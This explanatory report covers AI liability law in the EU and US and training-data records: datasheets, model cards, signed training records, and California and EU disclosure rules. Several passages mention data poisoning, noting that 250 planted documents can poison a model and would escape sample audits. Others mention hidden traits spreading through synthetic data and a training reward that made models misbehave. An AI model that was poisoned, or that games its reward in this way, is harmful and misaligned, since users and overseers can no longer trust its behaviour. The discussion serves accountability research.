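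In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing over whether to revive plans for an AI liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want a new law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari thinks the AI Act is enough. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen agreed with Kokalari at a summit that month, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. But the AI Act mainly sets out the precautions companies must take, and a fine paid to a regulator doesn't compensate the person harmed.

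### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court decided that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it.

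A chatbot company can compare itself to that publisher, but a publisher passes on a human author's ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before killing himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Other courts don't have to follow this early ruling by a trial judge. Still, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbots are now generally treated as products. They also think AI companies are unlikely to be able to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot company's own system writes the answers.

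Given the distinction between design and ideas, a customer in the warfarin case who complained only that the answer was false might face the same objection as the mushroom eaters. The customer would be safer arguing that the chatbot lacked an obvious safeguard, such as a check against known drug interactions. The customer could then also point to a chatbot with that check as a reasonable alternative design.

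Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and they cite dangerous medical advice as one example. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. A claim that a company misled the public depends largely on what it promised and what it knew, so the states may be able to prove their case without showing which training data caused any answer.

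Plaintiffs could find it unusually easy to prove what AI companies knew. VandeHei and Allen argue that these companies have documented their own foreseeable risks more publicly than any other industry, and that a company that knew of a danger and released the product anyway may face punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. The lawyers could also argue that frequent warnings show how seriously a company took safety. But a chief executive's speech about human extinction is weak evidence that the company knew its model might give dangerous drug advice. Internal test results would be much better evidence, but a developer that fears having to disclose them has a reason not to run the tests. Product liability that doesn't depend on what the developer knew would weaken that incentive.

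Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. That bill would not obviously help the developer in the warfarin case, because the customer used the chatbot directly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes several other senators from both parties pushing for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models.

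### Should developers pay when they were not at fault?

Product liability is a limited form of strict liability. The company pays even if it was not at fault, but only if the claimant proves a defect.

The argument for strict liability is strongest when nobody can predict or explain a failure. Victims would struggle to prove carelessness, so without strict liability they would bear the cost, which the developer could spread across millions of customers. The developer also decides whether to release the model at all, and negligence law hardly influences that decision. Suppose a careful developer expects to earn €4 million from a medical chatbot that will cause €5 million of injuries, none of which any reasonable precaution would prevent. A developer liable only for negligence would release the chatbot and keep the €4 million, leaving the victims with the €5 million loss. Strict liability would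 turn the release into a €1 million loss for the developer, which would then keep the chatbot off the market.

However, strict liability could also discourage products that do more good than harm. If the chatbot's good advice in the same example also spares other people €20 million of harm, keeping it off the market is a mistake, but the developer has little reason to count that benefit unless users pay for it. Medical advice is a likely case, since many people use a chatbot when they can't easily see a doctor. The requirement of a defect reduces this problem, because a court could decide that a chatbot that errs very rarely is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, but a developer can't be sure of that in advance.

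Businesses also worry about the cost. *Product liability extended*, from the association of German chambers of commerce (DIHK), warns of more litigation and notes that the new rules do not cap liability. The Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, raised concerns about the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers, in its opinion on the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Small companies may be hit hardest. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, thinks the new liability rules matter more to them than the AI Act does. Insurance can help, but a hidden fault in one popular model could lead to claims against many products at once, which insurers find harder to cover than unrelated accidents.

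A further objection is that strict liability would treat software more harshly than people. A pharmacist who takes proper care but still gives bad advice owes nothing in negligence, while the manufacturer of a chatbot that gives the same advice might have to pay. But a pharmacist's mistake affects one customer at a time, and other pharmacists may not repeat it, whereas a chatbot can repeat its mistake to thousands of customers before anyone corrects it.

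## What records of training data have been proposed, and what can they show?

A court can order a developer to hand over records of its training data only if somebody kept them. In 2018 four groups of researchers proposed standard forms for such records, and much of today's practice grew out of their proposals. A well-kept record shows where the data came from, what people did to it and what nobody has checked, but not how a model trained on it will behave.

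### Four proposals from 2018

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the makers of a dataset write one too, by answering questions under seven headings:

- Motivation: why did they create the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Composition: what does it contain, what errors does it have, and could a reader identify people from it?
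- Collection: how and when did they get the data, and did the people concerned know and consent?
- Preprocessing: what did they remove, change or label, and did they keep the original?
- Uses: what could people use it for, and what should nobody use it for?
- Distribution: who can have it, and under what licence?
- Maintenance: who will correct errors, and how will users hear about the corrections?

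Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read the questions before collecting data, while they could still change their plans. For the same reason, they didn't want software to fill in the answers. They tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. After taking legal advice, the researchers also asked for facts instead of asking directly about compliance.

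*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) focuses on whose language a dataset contains. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts and describes the variety of language precisely, for example as English spoken in Palo Alto. It also covers the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of the writers and of anyone who labelled the text. This information can help predict one kind of failure, because language software often works less well for people who differ from those in its training data.

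*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label for numerical tables with seven modules, of which only the basic description is compulsory. People write some of the others, such as the account of where the data came from. Software can produce the rest, including simple statistics, charts of how two columns vary together, and comparisons with trusted outside figures such as a census. The prototype worked only on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

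A model card describes a finished model in a page or two. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers state what a model is for and report its performance separately for different groups of people. The paper's example card for a smile detector showed that many of the older men it classified as smiling were not smiling. Training data gets less attention. According to the template, details about it "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the second example card, for a detector of toxic comments, describes the training data as proprietary. Even under the original proposal, then, a developer could publish a model card without revealing much about the model's training data.

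Companies and websites have since adapted these forms. EU law now requires a summary of training data that includes some of the same information, with sections on the provider, the data sources and the data processing (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

### A datasheet for a slice of the web

Suppose a developer takes Common Crawl's August 2026 release, keeps 30 million English pages about vehicle repair, including the retired mechanic's page on brakes, and tries to fill in a datasheet. The answers below are invented, but the difficulties are typical of web text.

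| Question | Answer | How good is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the team create the dataset, and who paid? | To teach a chatbot about repairs, at the developer's expense | Known |
| How many items does it contain? | 30 million pages | Known |
| How did the team choose them? | With a language filter and a classifier for repair advice | Known |
| Did the team keep the original pages? | Yes, and Common Crawl has them too | Known |
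| Did the writers consent? | The team didn't ask them | Known |
| When did people write the pages? | Mostly after 2010, but many pages have no date | Estimate |
| How many pages contain errors? | About 4%, judging from a sample | Estimate |
| Could a reader identify people? | Yes, on at least 12% of pages, according to a program that looks for names and addresses | Estimate |
| Do other people have rights in the text? | Probably on most pages, but few state a licence | Estimate |
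| What are the writers' ages and native languages? | Most pages don't give them | Nobody can answer |
| Which uses would be harmful? | Unsupervised advice on brakes, and others that the team hasn't thought of | Nobody can answer fully |

The developer can answer most questions about its own decisions but has much more trouble with questions about the pages, because strangers wrote them. Gebru and colleagues recognised that makers of scraped datasets often can't ask the writers for personal details or consent. They also accepted that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, so *Data Cards* (2022), a later template, covers only the suitable and unsuitable uses that a dataset's makers already know about.

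Estimates can still be useful. Suppose mechanics check 1,000 randomly chosen pages and find a wrong procedure on 40 of them. Then probably between 3% and 5.4% of the 30 million pages, or 0.9 million to 1.6 million, contain a wrong procedure. The precision of that percentage depends almost entirely on how many pages the mechanics check, so they could get an equally precise one for a far larger collection, such as FineWeb, which Hohensinner and colleagues put at up to 15 trillion tokens.

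The developer still wouldn't know which pages were wrong. The sample would also be nearly useless for finding anything rare. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among the 30 million, the chance of finding even one in the 1,000 checked pages would be less than 1%. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a model.

*A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) advises developers to state explicitly what information is missing rather than abandon a data statement because of the gaps. "Nobody has checked the repair advice" would be a more useful warning to a garage chain than a blank space. But such an admission could also hurt the developer in court. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose its makers to legal risk, which gives a company a reason to leave out the most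 useful information.

### How well do people keep these records?

A dataset's licence is among the easiest things to record, because its makers can choose one and state it, but the records are poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets, using the original papers and web pages. Three popular websites, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, gave no licence for between 69% and 72% of them. Further searching reduced that share to about 30%, so in most of these cases the information existed but was missing from the websites.

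Some of the licences listed on the websites were wrong. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The team confirmed this for 176, found no licence from the makers for 164, and found that the other 122 were for non-commercial or academic use only. The team counted data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial because of OpenAI's terms of use, although people dispute whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the data. Many of the mistakes apparently arose because contributors copied the licence for a project's software and assumed it also covered the data.

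The websites listed an overly permissive licence category for 16% to 29% of all 1,858 datasets. These figures include datasets with a restrictive licence for which the website listed no licence. A developer that relied on the websites could therefore break a dataset's terms without knowing it.

Model cards have similar gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. It reports that 44.2% had a card, although its own counts give 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so someone choosing a popular model would usually find a card, though not necessarily a complete one.

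| Section of the model card | Present in all cards | Present for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The team used keywords to detect these sections, so the percentages don't measure the quality of the contents. Only 32.7% of the training sections discussed the training data, which works out to about a quarter of all cards and a tenth of all models. The rest covered details such as the settings of the training software.

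Lack of time doesn't fully explain the gaps. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But each card described a single model, and a card for a corpus from thousands of sources would take much longer.

More models have cards now. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found cards for 66.4% of about 3 million models and 71.1% of about 1 million datasets, but it counted any card, regardless of its content. It also cites an earlier study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.47% described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. The spread of cards has therefore done little to help people find out what a model learned from.

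Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied how developers on Hugging Face were responding to the EU's AI Act. Of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps, only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Most of these contained a short statement that the product complied or that its users were responsible for complying. The statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had met the requirements. A garage chain that read "users are responsible for compliance" would learn nothing about the model's training data. The study could have missed developers who followed the law without naming it, and many models on the site may not fall under the relevant rules.

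### Records made by software

Developers often train on hundreds of datasets, and few will write a careful datasheet for each. Mahari and colleagues therefore built software that collects the sources, licences, languages and tasks of many datasets into a single list. When someone combines two collections, the software can combine their lists too. Automation loses the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would prompt, but it produces records that might not otherwise exist. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that tools had automatically written about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, the rarest section of the model cards.

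Automatic lists are still only as reliable as the information that people put into them. Mitchell and colleagues recognised the same weakness in model cards, whose accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes them. An AI bill of materials can partly solve this problem. The idea comes from software, where a bill of materials lists the components of a program. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that trains a model for a developer and makes the record itself:

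1. An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The platform doesn't let engineers run their own code, which could falsify the record.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the inputs, settings, software and results.
3. It calculates a hash of each file. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint, because changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code.
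4. It signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from the platform and that nobody has altered it since.

In the team's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

A valid record is good evidence that the platform trained a particular model on exactly these files. That could help the customer in the warfarin case. If a court ordered the software firm to disclose its fine-tuning data, an expert could hash the files and compare the result with the record, so the firm couldn't secretly remove its worst examples first. The firm also wouldn't have to publish the data beforehand, because nobody can reconstruct a large dataset from its hash.

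The record proves much less about what is in the files. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data will pass if it has a valid format. They suggest adding entries on consent and licensing, but a signature would prove only that somebody made those claims. The platform would still sign a mistaken licence from Hugging Face. The record also begins when the dataset arrives, so it leaves out the earlier crawling and filtering. If the starting model has no record of its own, what it learned earlier stays unknown. The team hopes later systems will link such records into a complete history.

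A reader must also trust whoever runs the platform, for example to protect its signing key, which an intruder could steal and use to forge records. The team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Other projects, such as Atlas, use processors with built-in security features to certify the training. This ties the developer to particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such processors.

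AIBoMGen is also far from able to record the training of a frontier model. It is a proof of concept that handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, and the team tested it on one computer with a single graphics card. Large developers write their own training software, which the platform does not allow. They could build similar recording into that software, but outsiders would need a reason to trust the records.

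### A full list of ingredients

A developer could not predict how a model will behave from even a perfect record of its training data. A complete datasheet for Graham and colleagues' economics answers would not have helped a developer foresee that training on them would also change the model's views on criminal justice. In Chen and colleagues' tests, leading AI models could not predict such side effects from the data either. Zhao and colleagues found that chance also affects how a model behaves. A record of the random seed would help someone repeat a training run, but they would still have to run it to see the result.

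A food label is useful partly because scientists know roughly what salt and sugar do to the body. Researchers know much less about what a given text does to a model. The effect can also depend on the rest of the training data, as it did with Tülu 3's coding datasets.

Records are more useful after something has gone wrong. For example, Xiao and Aranguri's most successful remedy for OLMo 2's harmful answers depended on a record of which model had written each training example. When auditors found links to child abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B, a developer with good records could check straight away whether it had used that dataset and which of its models were affected.

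Records also help to establish who knew what. If the datasheet for the repair pages lists the brake procedures as unchecked, the developer can't later claim to have believed that someone had checked them. Neither can a garage chain that read the datasheet before offering the chatbot to customers.

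## Do laws that require disclosure of training data produce accountability?

Laws that require developers to disclose their training data have so far produced little accountability. California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026, and in August the EU gained the power to fine developers that don't publish one. Most large developers now publish something, but usually too little for a writer to find out whether a model was trained on their work. The summaries are even less useful for predicting how a model will behave or explaining why it went wrong.

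### California's AB 2013

California passed its training data law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes what the law requires. The developer must post a "high-level summary" on its website that covers twelve topics:

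1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. roughly how many data points there are
4. what kinds of data there are
5. whether any of it is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning statistics about groups of consumers
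9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the collection took place, and whether it is still going on
11. when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model can have the same duty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair business practices, to enforce it.

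### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the training content on an official template, which appeared in July 2025 in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has three parts:

- **General information:** the developer, the model, and the kinds and approximate amounts of data.
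- **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
- **Data processing:** how the developer respected requests not to use material for training, and how it removed illegal content.

The EU's duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

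The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, for example under copyright or privacy law, so the Act calls for broad coverage without much technical detail. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less information about licensed data than about some other sources, and that developers may disclose more than the minimum.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told Californians

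*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the disclosures that the three companies published under AB 2013. OpenAI posted a short document that names only broad groups of data. OpenAI also said that it tries to reduce personal information in its datasets and that users can opt out of having their data used for training.

Google's statement is about as brief, although it covers generative AI in products from Search and YouTube to Pixel phones. Google was more direct about the legal risks, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.

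Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic in the law, including how the company acquires and processes data. But Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

The law's wording lets a developer be vague and still argue that it has complied. An early draft required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give ranges instead of exact numbers.

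Orr reports that the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, ranked the composition of training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Developers were particularly secretive about how they acquire data. That edition came out before AB 2013 took effect, so it is evidence of the problem the law was meant to solve, not of how well the law works.

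### How good are the EU summaries?

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for the training data summaries required by the EU law and found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the law. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A month earlier, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future had complained that OpenAI and Google had released major models with only very brief descriptions of their data.

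Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents with 242 measures, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. Each document earned a full point, half a point or nothing on each measure, and important measures counted for more. The transparency scores reflect whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, while the usefulness scores reflect whether people could find and understand it.

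| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

These scores show that even small organisations can fill in the template well. But they don't measure whether the answers are true, because the team had no access to the training data to check them. A high score also doesn't always mean that a developer has revealed much. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, so the template required it to disclose relatively little.

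Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its powers. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers work, has kept counting:

| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
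| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest from its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published summaries too. Some of the growth reflects new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines persuaded large companies to publish.

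The number of missing summaries is less certain, because a model that is only a modified version of another may not need its own summary, and outsiders often can't tell which models those are. For example, the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether OpenAI was required to publish one.

The number of published summaries has grown faster than their quality. None of the summaries that the lab has graded from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. In August the lab reported that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template includes a question about them. Most named Common Crawl without saying which release they used. Some wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.

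### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a developer can answer almost every question and reveal little. For text, OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens. The next box down covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include the training corpora of both Manacá-1B and Olmo 3, although Olmo 3's is about 300 times as large.

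OpenAI gave categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites" when asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled. It wrote that its private datasets from third parties cover a diverse set of domains. It ticked "other" instead of yes or no for the template's question on whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, and described broad partnerships that may include access to content.

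The collection dates are also unclear. OpenAI wrote that the crawled data was collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, so the earliest data may be pages that somebody else crawled. According to Popular AI, OpenAI said in its California disclosure that its data collection began around 2018. The two start dates may refer to different things, but a reader can't tell whether they do.

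Some answers are more useful. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and said that OpenAI may train on users' conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, depending on their settings. It also named three of its own models that had generated synthetic data, but not the other internal and third-party models it mentioned.

Maynard, who compiled a dataset of these summaries, argues that the template limits what each one can reveal, and that they are most useful when compared with each other.

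### Is the AI Office enforcing the rules?

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the Office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the rules on summaries.

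This is quick by the standards of EU regulation, but the Office has limited resources. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism in October of both the pace and the funding of enforcement. The Office's first decisions on summaries will matter because they should show whether it accepts categories of website in place of the domain names requested in the template.

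### Why disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws can fail because they require the wrong information (the specification gap), because nobody checks the disclosures (the enforcement gap), or because the disclosures change nothing (the impact gap).

To explain the specification gap, they distinguish five levels of transparency. The questions below are examples of what each level could help to answer.

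| Level | What outsiders get | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data | Did the developer use any personal information? |
| 1b | A description of how the developer obtained it | Did the developer license the data? |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about particular documents | Is my web page in the corpus? |
| 2b | Part of the data, such as a sample | Does the data represent people like me? |
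| 2c | All of the data | Which groups are missing from the whole corpus? |

AB 2013 and the EU summary provide only descriptions of training data. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book needs level 2a access, which no current law requires and a better-written summary would not provide.

Level 2a is difficult to apply because someone has to decide whether a paraphrase or translation of the book counts as a match. The model's output doesn't settle whether the book was in the training data either. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and can reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it.

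American food labels, which inspired several proposals for AI documentation, illustrate the gap between requiring disclosure and enforcing it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because an inspector can't buy a model and measure what went into it.

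California also gives developers little financial reason to be thorough. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation. Private claimants can't collect those penalties, and must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may help their authors sue it. Shen and colleagues point out that a company could rationally decide to break the disclosure law instead. EU fines are large enough to change that calculation if the AI Office is willing to impose them.

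The impact gap remains even if every answer is accurate. Few consumers will read a long account of training data, and those who do may have no real alternative if every good model was trained on much the same web pages. Companies can also respond unhelpfully. When US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, companies began listing it on more foods because they were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. Similarly, Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone tell one dataset from another.

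Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosure rules for journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret the information for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already interprets disclosures in this way, and its grades let a buyer compare developers without reading 80 summaries. But a buyer who learns that OpenAI scored D+ for usefulness still doesn't know what OpenAI trained on.

### Should developers have to explain their choices?

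Orr thinks the most important information about a dataset is why the developer chose its contents, and even a complete list of those contents would leave that out. People build datasets through trial and error, making many judgement calls. The documentation then makes the process look orderly, which hides the fact that they could have chosen differently. An outsider who doesn't know the reasons for a choice has difficulty challenging it.

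Olmo 3 shows why the reasons for selecting training data matter. A list of the web pages in its training data would not reveal that the quality classifier favoured text resembling helpful explanations. Someone who knows that can ask whether the classifier also favours confident mistakes, and can suggest a different classifier. Reasons also matter in a negligence case, because a court has to judge whether the developer's choices were careful.

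But a company can also revise its reasons afterwards, so a public statement of them may be no more reliable than the descriptions Orr criticises. Notes, emails and test results from when the decisions were made would be better evidence, though few companies would publish them willingly. Even accurate reasons can't explain effects that nobody intended. Tülu 3's developers had sensible reasons for including each of their datasets, but the model still learned to answer formally worded questions with computer code.

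### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company makes three constitutional claims:

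- The state would be taking its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets.
- The state would be forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

The trade secret argument has some force because developers compete partly through their choice of data. xAI says that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. xAI could reply that the secret is its selection of data, just as a recipe can be secret when its ingredients are not.

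On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data transparency law while xAI's challenge continues. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on general claims and had not shown that its own data was unusually sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

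The dispute over speech depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and has tailored it closely to that purpose. California says the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other commercial disclosures, so a less strict test should apply. Judge Bernal provisionally agreed that the summaries were commercial speech. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports a less strict test in its brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

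The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The court's ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could stay open for much longer. The law remains in force, and xAI has published a summary that names only broad categories of data.

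California can answer the trade secret claim by stressing how little detail the law requires. But it also has to argue that consumers learn something from the summaries, which is harder the less detail they contain. xAI has used this weakness, complaining that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues see the conflict between the two defenses as an example of their specification gap.

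### Could developers list every copyrighted work?

Another Californian bill, AB 412, would go much further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill in a June 2026 article that Techdirt republished as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026).

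The group argues that developers can't list the registered works in their training data. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works that developers could compare with that data. Some registered works, such as private software, have no public copy. A story on a web forum may not show who owns it or whether the owner registered it. The group expects large companies to cope by hiring lawyers and small developers to give up.

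The objection is convincing against requiring a complete list of works. The Data Provenance Initiative found that even the licences of well-known datasets were often missing or wrong, and those of web pages are harder to check. But the objection doesn't justify withholding information that is easier to collect. A developer that runs a crawler can record which domains it visited, and Common Crawl's index already gives the host of every page. OLMoTrace searches a corpus for exact wording, so a developer could build a similar service to tell authors whether a passage is in its corpus. Such a service would miss paraphrases, and the developer would have to prevent people from using it to extract private information. It would still tell many authors what they want to know, without requiring the developer to know who owns every page.

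### Copyright and privacy

OpenAI's summary is of limited use to the retired mechanic who wrote about brakes. It names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so the mechanic can look for it in the website's access records and block it in future. It also confirms that OpenAI used Common Crawl. But it doesn't identify the Common Crawl release or the domains, so the mechanic can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra trained on the page.

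The summaries can help somewhat more with privacy. Someone who uses ChatGPT can learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations and can change their settings. But a person whose details appear on someone else's website learns only that the training data contains some personal information, which was already likely.

Even if a precise answer let the mechanic prove that OpenAI had copied the page, a court might still decide that the copying was lawful. Disclosure gives people evidence, but whether they can act on it depends on copyright and privacy law.

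### Predicting and explaining behaviour

Some of AB 2013's supporters also expected it to improve how AI systems behave. According to Shen and colleagues, a legislative committee hoped that openness about data would reduce bias and false answers. California still argues in court that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limitations might come from.

The experiments on training data give little support to the idea that disclosure laws produce accountability. Even a complete record of Graham and colleagues' economics answers would not have revealed the side effects of training on them, and a summary contains much less. If somebody planted 250 poisoned documents in GPT-6 Astra's corpus, OpenAI would not have to change any answer in its EU summary.

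Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, for example by giving more weight to examples from a minority group. Neither law requires the developer to describe that part of training. Disclosure under either law also would not have revealed why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, since the main cause was a reward used in training rather than a dataset.

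Summaries may occasionally help explain a failure. The EU template includes a question about which models generated the synthetic data. If one of those models turned out to have a harmful hidden trait, an investigator could quickly identify other models that might have picked it up. But this works only if developers name the models, and OpenAI named only some of them.

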